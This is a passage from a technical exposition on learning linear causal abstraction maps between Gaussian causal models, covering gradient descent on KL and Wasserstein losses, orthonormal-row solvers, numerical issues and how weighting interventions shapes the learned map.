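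Gradient clipping prevents this by shrinking any gradient whose size exceeds a cap. With a cap of 10, the first step goes from 0.1 to 0.2, and t reaches 0.6 after five steps. Clipping does not help when t starts at 10, because the slope there is too small. A larger step size would help there but would be risky near zero, so KL(high‖mapped) needs an adaptive step size.

*Variational inference via Wasserstein gradient flows* (2022) fits a Gaussian to a target distribution by stochastic gradient descent and truncates the eigenvalues of the fitted covariance, only to make the convergence proof work. An abstraction learner cannot truncate Ŝ directly, because T determines Ŝ. Raising the small eigenvalues only in the formulas would cap the gradient but also change the loss.

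W2 is the easiest of these losses to descend in the running example because its curvature is 6 for all positive t. Once t is positive, any fixed step size below 1/3 converges. KL(high‖mapped) curves downward beyond t ≈ 2.16, so it flattens out for large maps.

A sensible initialization avoids most of these difficulties. Scaling each row so that the mapped variance equals the high-level variance gives t = 1 or −1. Fitting the high-level means by least squares instead gives t = 2, with the correct sign. The slopes at t = 2 are 1.5, 0.375 and 4, so an ordinary step size works for all three losses.

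The units of the high-level variables also affect the speed of descent for KL, even though its minimiser does not depend on them. If we record cancer in units ten times smaller, the unknown becomes 10t and the KL slope in it is ten times smaller, so the same step size moves the map one hundredth as far in the old units. For W2, the loss grows a hundredfold, which cancels this effect and leaves the path of descent unchanged.

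### The barrier where the map loses rank

Both KL losses are infinite at t = 0, where the map sends all the variation in cancer to a constant, and each loss has one minimum at positive t and another at negative t. At negative t, KL(mapped‖high) has a minimum of 1.87 at t ≈ −0.549, and KL(high‖mapped) has a minimum of 1.30 at t ≈ −2.303. The minima at positive t are lower, at 0.197 and 0.131 respectively. Gradient descent that starts at t = −1 and takes small steps cannot cross t = 0, so it converges to a map in which smoking prevents cancer.

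With more variables, the barrier is at every T for which Ŝ is singular. If S is invertible, this happens exactly when the rows of T are linearly dependent. The rows of a constructive map have their nonzero entries in different columns, so they become dependent only if one of them is zero.

If each row has a single free entry, descent in small steps can never change that entry's sign. Six high-level variables then have 64 sign patterns, each with its own minimum, and 50 starts with random signs have only about a 54 per cent chance of including the right one. Fitting the means first takes much less computation than adding restarts.

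W2 is finite at t = 0, and at x = 1 it has no minimum on the negative side. For negative t, the best coupling pairs high values of the noise in X₃ with low values of the noise in Y₂, and the loss is

(t − 2)² + 2(t + 1)².

For negative t, the loss has slope 6t, so it falls as t rises towards zero. It keeps falling beyond zero, where the slope jumps to −8, so there is no barrier, but whether gradient descent crosses zero depends on the step size. Each step multiplies a negative t by 1 minus six times the step size. With a step size below 1/6, t approaches zero without ever passing it. With a step size between 1/6 and 1/3, t jumps to the positive side and converges to 4/3. Once t is nearly zero, a small random perturbation is also enough to cross, because descent on the positive side then moves t further from zero.

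The case x = 1 turns out to be the borderline. Let M be the mean squared value at which the interventions set X₁. For negative t, the slope of the averaged squared W2 is

(2M + 4)t + 4(1 − M).

If M is above 1, the slope is negative as t approaches zero from below, so descent crosses zero with any step size. If M is below 1, W2 also has a minimum at negative t, where t = −2(1 − M)/(M + 2). For example, if the interventions set X₁ to ½ or −½, M is ¼ and this minimum is at t = −0.667. The loss there is 2.0, compared with 3.0 at t = 0 and 0.22 at the better minimum, t = 1.111. Only the means depend on the sign of the effect, and small interventions barely change them.

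### Ways around the barrier

A row with two or more free entries can change sign without becoming zero. Suppose the cancer row may also use tar, so that Y₂ = aX₂ + bX₃. Under do(X₁ = 1), Y₂ has mean a + b and variance (a + b)² + b². The effect a + b can therefore pass through zero while a nonzero b keeps the variance positive.

Suppose descent starts at the wrong-sign minimum of KL(mapped‖high), where a = 0 and b = −0.549. This point is no longer a minimum, because the slope in a is −0.64. Small gradient steps raise a, and the effect reaches zero when a is about 0.7 and b is about −0.7. There the map takes the difference between tar and cancer, which does not depend on smoking, and the mapped variance is about 0.5. The effect keeps rising until descent ends at the only local minimum, a = 1.618 and b = 0.

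The loss at that point is 0.056, below the 0.197 of the best map that uses X₃ alone. However, the map computes "cancer" from tar and does not use cancer. Tar responds to smoking as strongly as cancer does and has half the noise variance, so it fits the high-level variable better. Extra entries make descent easier, but they also allow maps that a user may not want.

Adding the same independent noise to both distributions, which earlier made KL finite under hard interventions, also lowers the barrier. With noise of variance 1, the magnitude of the slope of KL(high‖mapped) at t = 0.1 falls from 2890 to 2.9. The minimum of KL(mapped‖high) at negative t disappears, but that of KL(high‖mapped) only moves to t = −2.16. Noise of variance 10 removes both negative-t minima. A learner could therefore start with a lot of noise to find the right sign, then reduce it because noise also shifts the minimiser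 at positive t.

### Descent with orthonormal rows

D'Acunto and colleagues exclude the barrier by requiring T to have orthonormal rows. Tᵀy then has the same length as y for every vector y, so no eigenvalue of TSTᵀ can be smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of S. If S is invertible, the loss is therefore smooth at every allowed map and its gradient is bounded.

This restriction makes the set of allowed maps harder to search. If T has orthonormal rows, so does −T, but their midpoint is zero, which does not. The set is therefore not convex, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it. In the running example, the restriction would allow only t = 1 and t = −1, so there would be no continuous range of t to descend over. The restriction becomes useful when each high-level variable draws on several low-level ones.

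The maps that satisfy the orthonormality condition form a set called the Stiefel manifold. Riemannian methods, which optimise over curved surfaces, move in a direction tangent to the surface and then return to it by an operation called a retraction. Splitting methods keep two copies of the map, impose the orthonormality condition on only one, and gradually force the two to agree.

LinSEPAL-ADMM, the first of the solvers that D'Acunto and colleagues propose, combines the two ideas. It minimises KL(high‖mapped) plus a penalty on the absolute values of entries that prior knowledge says should be zero. The penalty has a kink at zero, so the method gives those entries to a separate matrix and repeats these steps:

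1. Update T on the manifold by conjugate gradients, with a quadratic penalty for disagreeing with the separate matrix.
2. Move each entry of the separate matrix towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it is already closer than that.
3. Add the remaining disagreement to a running total, which pushes the two matrices together in the next round.

Step 1 requires an inner descent, while step 2 has an exact formula. LinSEPAL-ADMM stops when the disagreement and the changes between rounds are small. D'Acunto and colleagues know of no convergence proof for the general method behind LinSEPAL-ADMM, so they don't guarantee that it converges.

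LinSEPAL-PG solves the same penalised problem without a separate matrix. At each step, it replaces the KL loss with its linear approximation at the current map and keeps the penalty exact. It uses a variant of Newton's method to find the tangent direction that minimises their sum plus a quadratic term that grows with the length of the step. It then halves the step until the loss falls enough, and returns to the manifold with a QR decomposition, which makes the rows orthonormal again.

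This method inherits a proof of "global convergence", which in its literature means that from any start it approaches a stationary point, where no small allowed move lowers the objective to first order. That point need not be the global minimum. LinSEPAL-PG stops once the KL loss is below 10⁻⁴ or after 1,000 iterations. The threshold suits problems in which an exact map exists, but if the smallest attainable loss is above it, the method always runs all 1,000 iterations.

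In both methods, the penalty only discourages forbidden entries, so the result need not be constructive. When prior knowledge is incomplete, the penalty also biases the entries it covers. CLinSEPAL instead builds the restriction into the map by writing Tᵀ as an entry-by-entry product of three matrices: a known mask of possible links, a learned choice among those links, and the coefficients. Each low-level variable must go to exactly one high-level variable, and each high-level variable must receive at least one.

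The product makes the problem harder because the constraint involves both the links and the coefficients. CLinSEPAL updates them in turn. For the coefficients, it replaces the KL loss with its linear approximation plus a quadratic term. The resulting problem has an exact solution for each coefficient, and the method repeats the approximation with shrinking steps until the coefficients converge. It updates the links by solving a quadratic program, a standard problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

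Separate copies enforce the remaining conditions. CLinSEPAL restores orthonormality by using a polar decomposition to compute the exact nearest matrix with orthonormal columns. If the user already knows all the links, the method is much simpler because it only has to learn the coefficients. The convergence proof covers the inner updates of the coefficients and links, but the evidence that the whole procedure converges is empirical.

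All three methods can stop at a poor local minimum. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore run each one from 50 random starts when the links are known and from 30 when they are partly unknown, and keep the map with the lowest KL. These repeated runs multiply the computation needed for every problem.

Felekis and colleagues place no restriction on T, so ordinary gradient descent is enough for their W2 loss. Their full min–max method alternates it with updates to the noise distributions. They split the loss into its quadratic terms and the trace of the matrix root, and they call the trace non-smooth because of kinks like the one at t = 0. Their algorithm updates T using the gradient of the whole loss, although one sentence in their appendix can be read as using the quadratic terms alone. The whole loss is necessary because the quadratic terms alone give t = 2/3 at x = 1, the same shrunken map as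 least squares with independent pairs.

The noise updates replace the trace of the root with an upper bound, √(tr Ŝ · tr Σ), which is quick to compute. This bound would work poorly for updating T, because the covariance part of the loss would become (√tr Ŝ − √tr Σ)², which compares only total variances. For the two high-level variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, mapped variances of 1.9 and 0.1 would then give zero covariance error.

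### Replacing the objective with an equation

In February 2026, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa proposed a different approach for networks of abstractions. Their goal is to find which models in a collection are abstractions of which others. Ten models form 45 pairs, and minimising a nonconvex KL loss many times for each pair is expensive. Their method, SPECTRAL, drops the loss and looks directly for a map with orthonormal rows that satisfies

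TSTᵀ = Σ.

S factors as AAᵀ, where the columns of A are the eigenvectors of S, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The columns of C are the eigenvectors of Σ, each divided by the square root of its eigenvalue. Both A and C leave out eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero. Then CᵀΣC = I, and the equation implies that Q = AᵀTᵀC has orthonormal columns. The paper defines C with multiplication instead of division, which is probably a misprint. For example, if S and Σ are both the number 4 and T = 1, the map is exact, and division gives Q = 1 as required, but multiplication gives Q = 4.

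SPECTRAL now has to find a masked T and a matrix Q that are linked by this linear equation and both satisfy an orthonormality condition. It imposes the condition on a copy of T instead of on T itself. When the copy and Q are fixed, the best T solves a least-squares problem. When T is fixed, polar decompositions give the copy and Q. Every update is exact, so the method needs no inner descent or step size for T.

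It also works when S and Σ are singular, as they are in a network whose models all agree. The condition on Q checks only directions in which Σ has variance. When it holds, TSTᵀ has no variance in the other directions, because S and Σ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and therefore the same total variance, and a map with orthonormal rows cannot increase total variance.

Before running SPECTRAL on a pair, the search applies a quick test to the eigenvalues of Σ and S. With both sets in increasing order, an exact map with orthonormal rows can exist only if the i-th eigenvalue of Σ lies between the i-th and the (i + ℓ − h)-th eigenvalues of S. Because abstractions compose, the search also skips the problem for models 1 and 3 if it has already found a map from model 1 to model 2 and one from model 2 to model 3.

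The orthonormality conditions are still nonconvex, so SPECTRAL can fail to find an existing exact map. It finds more of the true links with up to 100 starts per pair than with up to 10. A more basic limitation is that the method tests for exact maps and does not rank inexact ones. When no exact map exists, the equation has no solution, and nothing guarantees that the final iterate is near the minimiser of KL or W2.

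### Computing the formulas

For one intervention, forming TS takes about hℓ² multiplications, while inverting Ŝ or taking a matrix root takes a multiple of h³. With 1,000 low-level and 10 high-level variables, hℓ² is ten million and h³ is one thousand. A matrix root takes several times as many operations as an inverse, but this hardly matters unless the two models are similar in size. Hard interventions that fix the same variables at different values have the same S, so the learner computes TS and Ŝ only once for all of them.

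The solvers differ more clearly in how much computation each iteration takes. D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa report about Kℓ³ operations for the earlier methods, where K is the number of inner iterations, and about ℓ³ for SPECTRAL. The ℓ³ comes from solving a linear system with one unknown for each low-level variable. The system's matrix depends only on S, Σ and the mask, so a program can factorise it once and make later iterations faster.

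The standard way to compute KL uses the Cholesky factor of Ŝ, a lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = Ŝ. Solving triangular systems with L avoids computing the inverse of Ŝ explicitly, and ln det Ŝ is twice the sum of the logarithms of L's diagonal entries. Computing the determinant before taking its logarithm can fail. With 400 independent variables of variance 0.1, the determinant is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

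Numerical accuracy depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Ŝ. Double precision carries about 16 digits, and a ratio of 10¹² can make 12 of them inaccurate. KL(high‖mapped) is more sensitive to this ratio because its gradient applies Ŝ⁻¹ twice. Since KL does not depend on the high-level coordinates, we can first choose coordinates in which Σ is the identity. Near an exact map, Ŝ is then also close to the identity, and the loss of accuracy disappears. The same change of coordinates would alter the W2 loss and possibly its minimiser.

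Computing a pseudo-inverse also requires a threshold below which eigenvalues count as zero, because rounding can turn an exact zero into 10⁻¹⁶, whose inverse is 10¹⁶. If an eigenvalue crosses this threshold during descent, the loss jumps, and the gradient does not reflect the jump.

Matrix roots cause numerical problems mainly in the gradient. The slope of √λ is infinite at λ = 0, so automatic differentiation of the W2 formula can multiply infinity by zero under a hard intervention. Some routines also divide by differences between eigenvalues, which fails when two are equal. The formula with R avoids differentiating the root but still appears to require an inverse.

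We can remove that inverse too. Let F be any matrix with FFᵀ = S, such as KDΛ^½ from the reduced form under a hard intervention. Compute the singular value decomposition of Σ^½TF, and let W be the same matrix with every singular value replaced by 1. Then RTF = Σ^½W, and the gradient of the squared W2 is

2δmᵀ + 2(TF − Σ^½W)Fᵀ.

The singular values also give the loss, because their sum is the trace of the matrix root. This version works even at t = 0 in the running example, where W can be 1 or −1 and the formula gives −8 or 0, the slopes on the two sides of the kink. Choosing −8 moves the map towards the correct sign.

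Near an exact map, rounding affects the losses before it affects their gradients. If the mapped variance is one billionth too large, KL is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the formula computes it from terms of size 1 with rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, so the result can be negative. The squared W2 formula has the same problem. The gradients are proportional to the error in the variance and remain accurate to several digits. At that precision, a learner should stop when the gradient is small, because a line search on the losses would only compare rounding errors.

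## Combining the errors of many interventions

To get a single number to minimise, a learner takes either the weighted average, Σᵢ qᵢDᵢ(T), or the maximum, maxᵢ Dᵢ(T), of the errors Dᵢ(T) of the map T under each intervention i. Both rules lead to the same maps when an exact map exists, but otherwise the choice of weights and rule can change the learned map more than the choice of divergence does.

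### When the weights make no difference

Suppose that at least one allowed map is exact. Every Dᵢ is zero at that map, so the weighted average is also zero there. This is the minimum because divergences are never negative. With positive weights, the average is zero only if every Dᵢ is zero, so the minimisers are exactly the maps with Dᵢ(T) = 0 for all i, whatever the weights. By the same argument, minimising the largest Dᵢ instead of the average gives the same maps.

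*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) states this result for a finite list of interventions. When q is continuous and the interventions are hard interventions that fix the same variable at different values, the exception for interventions of probability zero is harmless. The mean error changes continuously with the value, so an error at one value would also appear at nearby values, which together have positive probability.

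Giving an intervention zero weight is different from giving it a small weight. With do(X₁ = 0) alone, t and −t fit equally well, but any positive weight on do(X₁ = 1) rules out the wrong sign.

Even when an exact map exists, the weights affect how quickly descent reaches it. With V₂ at variance 8, the averaged squared W2 for positive t is

(M + 2)(t − 2)²,

where M is again the mean of x², now under the weights q. The minimum is at t = 2 for every M, but a larger M makes the curve steeper. Starting from t = 1 with a step size of 0.01, ten steps of gradient descent reach t = 1.46 if M = 1 and t = 1.92 if M = 9.

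Finite data also make the weights matter. Estimated means and covariances contain sampling errors, so usually no map makes all the estimated divergences zero, and the weights determine the compromise among them. It makes sense to give more weight to interventions with more samples, because their moments are estimated more reliably. This reason for unequal weights weakens as the data grow, but when no exact map exists, the weights matter even with unlimited data.

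### The answer as a function of M

In the original running example, where V₂ has variance 2, the weights enter all three main losses only through M. The variances are the same for every x, and the squared mean error, (t − 2)²x², averages to (t − 2)²M. For positive t, the averaged losses are

W2²:  M(t − 2)² + 2(t − 1)²,

KL(mapped‖high):  ½[ t² + M(t − 2)²/2 − 1 − ln t² ],

KL(high‖mapped):  ½[ 1/t² + M(t − 2)²/(2t²) − 1 + ln t² ].

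Setting the derivatives to zero gives, in the same order,

t = (2M + 2)/(M + 2),

(2 + M)t² − 2Mt − 2 = 0,

t² + Mt − (1 + 2M) = 0.

Suppose the list contains do(X₁ = 0) and do(X₁ = 3). The table shows the best positive t for several ways of combining them.

| Combination | M | W2 | KL(mapped‖high) | KL(high‖mapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on x = 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 90% on x = 0, 10% on x = 3 | 0.9 | 1.310 | 1.197 | 1.283 |
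| Equal weights | 4.5 | 1.692 | 1.579 | 1.631 |
| Maximum | – | 1.818 | 1.741 | 1.765 |

The values differ much more down each column than across each row. As M goes from zero to infinity, the t given by each loss takes every value between 1 and 2, so a user could obtain any effect of smoking in that range by choosing the interventions. Changing the weights can also cancel the effect of changing the divergence. For example, W2 with M = 1 and KL(mapped‖high) with M = 1.75 both give t = 4/3.

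A similar result holds for larger models when hard interventions fix the same set of variables at different values, the noise has zero mean, and the high-level values depend linearly on the low-level ones. The averaged squared W2 and both averaged KL losses then depend on the weights only through the average squares and products of the values at which the variables are fixed. Two very different lists of experiments with the same averages give the same objective.

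### The case for each rule

Kekić and colleagues choose the average because they want a model that performs well on typical interventions. They contrast the average with the maximum, which Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed in 2020. They also suggest choosing the distribution of interventions from domain knowledge, so that the learned causes capture the changes in the target that matter most. Similarly, Dyer and colleagues point out that a government may prefer some policies to others, for example because they cost less, and that the weights can reflect these preferences.

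The average is also easier to minimise. A learner can estimate its gradient from a random batch of interventions, as Dyer and colleagues do. The gradient of the maximum depends only on the intervention with the largest error, so the learner has to find it first. When two interventions are nearly tied for the largest error, gradient descent can alternate between them.

The main argument for using the maximum is that no error on the list can exceed it. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, leave the combining rule open but use the maximum themselves because it gives a robust, worst-case evaluation. If the reported score is an average, a user can run an intervention whose error is far above it. For example, if 100 interventions have equal weight and an average error of 0.01, one of them can have an error of 1.

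Dyer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and limit how common such cases can be. Applied directly to KL, Markov's inequality implies that interventions with an error of at least ε have a total weight of at most the average error divided by ε. If the average is 0.01, for example, at most 10 per cent of the weight is on interventions with errors of 0.1 or more. Their bound replaces the average KL with an average cross-entropy, which they can estimate from simulator output. Their proof requires finitely many states. For Gaussians, the KL can be computed exactly, so this replacement is unnecessary.

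The maximum also has a drawback, because it makes the result depend on the most extreme intervention included, which may be the least realistic one. In the running example, the errors at x = 0 and x = 3 have the same variance part, but only the error at x = 3 has a mean part. The error at x = 3 is therefore at least as large for every t, so x = 0 never affects the maximum. On a longer list, only the value furthest from zero would affect it. If X₁ could take any value, the maximum would be infinite for every t except 2, and learning would select t = 2 however badly it fitted the noise.

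An epidemic simulation in Dyer and colleagues' paper shows the effect the weights can have. The low-level model places people on a grid, where infection passes between neighbours. A fixed map counts how many are susceptible, infected and recovered. The method learns a faster high-level model and an intervention map by minimising the average KL(mapped‖high). One version puts all the weight on interventions that set the initial infections and keep the infection and recovery rates constant. The other puts some of the weight on lockdowns, which stop transmission for a few days.

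On test interventions that included lockdowns, the most accurate of three kinds of high-level model had a mean squared error of 0.34 after training with lockdowns and 1.85 after training without them. In one example, the version trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections.

Adding lockdowns also raised the error on tests without them. The same model's error rose from 0.25 to 0.36, while the error of the simplest high-level model, a standard set of differential equations in which training could adjust only the intervention map, rose from 0.44 to 1.84. This is consistent with the result for exact maps. A flexible model can nearly fit all the interventions at once, so the weights have little effect on it, while a rigid model has to give up accuracy on some interventions to gain it on others.

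### Weights that nobody chose

Felekis and colleagues observe that earlier work often gives all interventions equal weight, even though some policies are more likely or more costly than others. Even with equal weights, several features of the problem can make some interventions count much more than others.

The choice of which interventions to include affects the objective, even when all of them have equal weight. In the smoking problem of Felekis and colleagues, six low-level interventions correspond to three high-level ones. One of the six is the absence of any intervention, two correspond to "no smoking", and three correspond to "smoking". Equal weights on the six therefore put half the total weight on "smoking" and only a sixth on the case without intervention. Adding another version of an existing experiment would change the objective further.

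The size of the intervention matters too, because the squared mean error grows with x². Suppose nine experiments set X₁ to 1 and a tenth sets it to 10. With equal weights, M is 10.9, of which the tenth experiment contributes 10. That one experiment raises the best t under W2 from 1.333 to 1.845. This may be desirable, since a large intervention reveals the effect of smoking more clearly, but the linear model may be least accurate at extreme values.

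The choice of divergence also affects how much weight each intervention's error gets when the variances differ between interventions. In the running example, Y₂ has variance 6 without an intervention and variance 2 under do(Y₁ = y). For Y₂ alone, if the mapped standard deviation is 10 per cent too large in both cases, the squared W2 is 0.06 without an intervention and 0.02 under do(Y₁ = y), while KL(mapped‖high) is 0.0097 in both. W2 therefore gives more weight to errors of scale where the outcomes vary more, which usually means less weight for hard interventions because they usually reduce variation.

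Errors in the mean behave differently, because KL measures them relative to the noise and W2 does not. The same mean error adds equally to the squared W2 with or without the hard intervention, but it adds three times as much to KL(mapped‖high) with the intervention as without it. An intervention that fixes nearly every source of variation can therefore dominate an average of KL divergences even if its mean errors are small in absolute terms.

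KL(high‖mapped) divides mean errors by the mapped variance, so these implicit weights depend on T and change during descent. Suppose the map sets Y₂ = aX₂ + bX₃. The mapped variance is (a + b)² + b² under do(X₁ = x), and b² under an intervention that fixes both X₁ and X₂. The same mean error therefore counts twice as much under the second intervention if a = 0, and five times as much if a = b. The learner can lower the loss by increasing the mapped variance under the interventions whose means it predicts badly.

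Divergences with an upper limit can have the opposite problem. If do(X₁ = 0) has 95 per cent of the weight and do(X₁ = 20) has 5 per cent, then M is 20. W2 gives t = 1.909 and KL(mapped‖high) gives t = 1.867, so the rare large intervention largely determines both. The averaged squared Hellinger distance is lowest at t = 1, where it is 0.05, and has another local minimum of about 0.096 near t = 1.84. At t = 1, the map fits x = 0 perfectly and fails almost completely at x = 20, but that failure can add at most 0.05 to the average. A bounded loss can thus treat a rare intervention as an outlier, which is useful if the experiment went wrong but harmful if someone plans to carry out that intervention as a policy.

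### Normalising the errors

We could try to remove these implicit weights by putting the errors on a common scale before combining them. One method divides each error by the error of a trivial map, such as the one that sends everything to zero, which gives the fraction of the trivial map's error that remains. With W2, the trivial map has a squared error of 2 at x = 0 and 38 at x = 3, so dividing by these gives the first intervention 19 times as much weight relative to the second as before. The best t falls from 1.692 to 1.184. This method does not work with KL because the trivial map's error is infinite.

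Dividing by the smallest error that any map can attain under the same intervention looks more natural, but fails at x = 0, where that error is zero. We can subtract it instead. Subtracting constants has no effect on the minimiser of an average, but it does affect the maximum. It turns the objective into the largest avoidable error, which decision theorists call regret. For the squared W2 at x = 0 and x = 3, the regrets are

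2(t − 1)² and 11(t − 20/11)².

The larger of the two values is smallest at t ≈ 1.574, where they are equal. Unlike the ordinary maximum, this rule takes both interventions into account. It excludes the error of 1.64 at x = 3, which is unavoidable for any t.

Taking the square root of each error before averaging also changes the minimiser, which is easy to overlook. The average squared W2 gives larger errors more influence than the average W2 does. The minimiser of the maximum error stays the same, because the same intervention is the worst either way. The table lists these rules for the two equally weighted interventions.

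| Rule, with W2 and x = 0 or 3 | Best t |
|---|---|
| Average squared error, relative to the trivial map | 1.184 |
| Maximum regret | 1.574 |
| Average W2 | 1.636 |
| Average squared W2 | 1.692 |
| Maximum | 1.818 |

Each of these rules implies a judgment about which errors matter most. Dividing by the trivial map's error measures each intervention's error relative to the size of its outcomes, which suits a user who cares about relative accuracy. If the outcome is the number of deaths, the raw error is more appropriate, because an error of 100 deaths is equally bad under every policy. Any divisor should be independent of T, because training could otherwise lower the score by increasing the divisor.

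### Interventions that share map entries

The weights matter because the errors of many interventions depend on the same entries of T, and the values that minimise one error may not minimise another. In the running example, t is the only free entry, and its best value under W2 is 1 at x = 0 and 1.818 at x = 3. If each intervention depended on its own part of the map, every error could be minimised separately and the weights would not matter.

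*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for models with finitely many states. Its maps assign each low-level value to a high-level value, and its objective is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) over a set of cause-and-effect pairs. Two pairs that both involve smoking, for example, share the map for that variable, so a change that reduces one pair's error can increase the other's.

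They compare three approaches. The independent approach solves each pair separately and then combines the solutions. The sequential approach solves the pairs in order and keeps the parts of the map that it has already learned. Their own approach descends on all the pairs jointly. Applied to the running example with W2, these approaches give different answers:

- Independent solutions, combined by an ordinary average, give t = (1 + 1.818)/2 = 1.409.
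- Sequential solution gives t = 1 or t = 1.818, depending on which intervention comes first.
- Joint minimisation of the average gives t = 1.692.

The joint answer is also an average of 1 and 1.818, but with weights of 2 and 11. These weights are the coefficients in the two regret formulas, and they measure how quickly each error grows as t moves away from its best value. Averaging the separate solutions ignores this difference in growth.

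Zennaro and colleagues tested the approaches on four problems small enough to find the best map by checking every possibility. They measured each learned map's distance from the best one as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The average distance was 0.85 for the joint approach, 1.45 for the sequential one and 3.25 for the independent one. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.64, 1.55 and 2.06 respectively. The joint approach took about twice as long as the independent one. The tests used discrete maps and the maximum of non-Gaussian divergences, so the sizes of the differences may not carry over to linear maps, but the reason for them does.

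The method also allows weights inside the maximum, minimising the largest κᵢDᵢ. Unlike weights in an average, these tend to equalise the weighted errors of two conflicting interventions, so the one with twice the weight ends up with half the error of the other. If only one weighted error is at the maximum, small changes to the other weights have no effect.

In one test, Zennaro and colleagues put 80 per cent of the weight on the effect of smoking on cancer. The error for that effect fell from 0.28 to 0.25, less than the standard deviation between runs, and the other two errors hardly changed. Even at 0.25, its weighted error was still far above the others, so reducing it further would have been the main way to improve the objective. Since weights only affect the choice among the available maps, this suggests that few of those maps had a lower error for smoking and cancer, or that descent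 did not find them.

The paper suggests weighting each intervention in proportion to the amount of data from it, assuming that people collect more data on the interventions that matter. This weighting is reasonable when an exact map exists and sampling error is the only problem. Otherwise, it makes the learned map depend on which experiments were cheap or convenient.

We can detect a conflict by checking each error's gradient separately. At t = 1.692, the slopes of the squared W2 are 2.77 at x = 0 and −2.77 at x = 3. The average slope is zero, so descent stops, but neither intervention is at its own minimum. If both slopes were zero, changing the weights would not move the solution.

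Sometimes the intervention map ω causes the conflict. Suppose that, as in the smoking problem, ω pairs both do(X₁ = 0) and do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1) with do(Y₁ = 0). The mapped distributions of Y₂ are N(0, 2t²) and N(t, t²), and the method compares both with N(0, 2). As the weight moves from the first intervention to the second, the best t under W2 falls from 1 to 0.71. At t = 0.71, the second squared error is still 1, because a smaller t reduces the mean error but also removes too much noise. No weighting can make both errors small, so it is better to give the second intervention its own high-level counterpart or to include tar in the high-level model.

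### Averaging the distributions first

Some methods reverse the order and average the distributions before comparing them. The Wasserstein barycentre of a set of distributions is the distribution with the smallest weighted average squared W2 to all of them. For Gaussians N(mᵢ, Sᵢ) with weights qᵢ, the barycentre is also Gaussian. Its mean is the weighted average of the mᵢ, and its covariance S* satisfies

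S* = Σᵢ qᵢ (S*^½ Sᵢ S*^½)^½.

In one dimension, the barycentre's standard deviation is the average of the individual Gaussians' standard deviations. A mixture instead pools the outcomes, so the equal mixture of N(−6, 2) and N(6, 2) has two peaks and a variance of 38, while their barycentre is N(0, 2).

A learner can compute one barycentre for each level and look for a map that aligns the two. This is cheap, because it replaces a long list of comparisons with one. In the running example, let x̄ be the average value at which the interventions set X₁. The low-level barycentre maps to N(tx̄, 2t²) and the high-level one is N(2x̄, 2), so for positive t the squared W2 is

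(t − 2)²x̄² + 2(t − 1)².

This is the earlier loss with x̄² in place of M. M equals x̄² plus the variance of x across interventions, so the barycentre discards that variance. For x = 0 and x = 3, the best t falls from 1.692 to 1.529.

If the interventions set X₁ to −3 and 3, averaging the experiments loses all information about the effect of smoking on cancer, even though the individual experiments show clearly that smoking increases it. The barycentres have mean zero for every t, so t = 1 and t = −1 both align them perfectly. Minimising the average error per intervention instead gives t = 1.818.

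In several dimensions, averaging can even make an exact map look wrong. In the chain, smoking (X₁) has variance 1 both without an intervention and when an intervention fixes tar, so a map that copies smoking to a high-level variable with variance 1 is exact in both cases. But the barycentre of the two low-level distributions gives smoking a variance of 0.96. The optimal coupling pairs whole states, so it matches smoking less closely in order to match cancer more closely, because cancer's correlation with smoking disappears when tar is fixed. The learner would then scale up a map that was already correct.

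Felekis and colleagues use a baseline that averages the distributions at each level into a barycentre, then aligns the two barycentres. Its Gaussian version first reduces the low-level barycentre to h dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The final map omits the offset that would align the means.

Another difficulty is that the baseline weights all interventions equally within each level, and in the smoking problem these weights do not match across levels. If smoking averages zero without an intervention, it averages 0.5 over the six low-level interventions but 0.33 over the three high-level ones. Even a map that copies smoking perfectly cannot make these averages equal. The method could avoid this by giving each high-level intervention the total weight of its low-level counterparts.

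On uncontaminated Gaussian data, the barycentre baseline has an average error of 2.63 on the smoking problem (SLC), compared with 1.25 for gradient descent on the average W2 loss over individual interventions. On LiLUCAS, a linear lung cancer problem with six low-level and three high-level variables, the errors are 5.75 and 5.45. Comparing interventions individually therefore gives a lower error on both problems, but the gap is large only on SLC. The intervention map may partly explain why the gap is smaller on LiLUCAS, where a single high-level intervention stands for three quite different low-level ones, including one that fixes genetics and another that fixes allergy. Conflicts like this limit how well any learned map can do.

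These Gaussian results do not isolate the effect of averaging, because the baseline also differs in its use of principal components and in dropping the offset. The sample-based versions give a cleaner comparison, because their baseline averages the causal mechanisms over interventions and then minimises the same kind of paired squared error as the method that treats interventions individually. On uncontaminated data, the baseline again has the higher error, at 86 against 57 for SLC and 561 against 310 for LiLUCAS. The baseline can have the lower error when the test data come from shifted or nonlinear models.

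The battery manufacturing data are an exception even without contamination. The barycentre baseline has an error of 84 (standard deviation 14) there, compared with 94 (standard deviation 26) for individual comparisons, so the difference is uncertain. The formula for the running example suggests why averaging does little harm here. The low-level interventions set the gap of a coating machine to 75, 110, 180 or 200 micrometres. The square of the average gap, x̄², is 89 per cent of the mean square, M, so the barycentre loses little.

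## Estimated moments, non-Gaussian data and shifted noise

The loss comparisons so far used the true means and covariances of Gaussian distributions. In practice, a learner must estimate these moments from samples, the data may not be Gaussian, and the noise may change after training. Any of these can move the best map, and sampling error moves it in opposite directions for different losses.

### Sample means and covariances

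The usual approach, plug-in estimation, puts sample means and covariances into the formulas in place of the true ones. The sample moments are unbiased, but the losses are nonlinear functions of them and so are biased. With n independent samples at each level, the squared mean error is too large on average by

(tr Ŝ + tr Σ)/n.

Since tr Ŝ grows with T, the W2 loss gains a small penalty on large maps. Least squares with independent pairs has the same penalty, but not divided by n.

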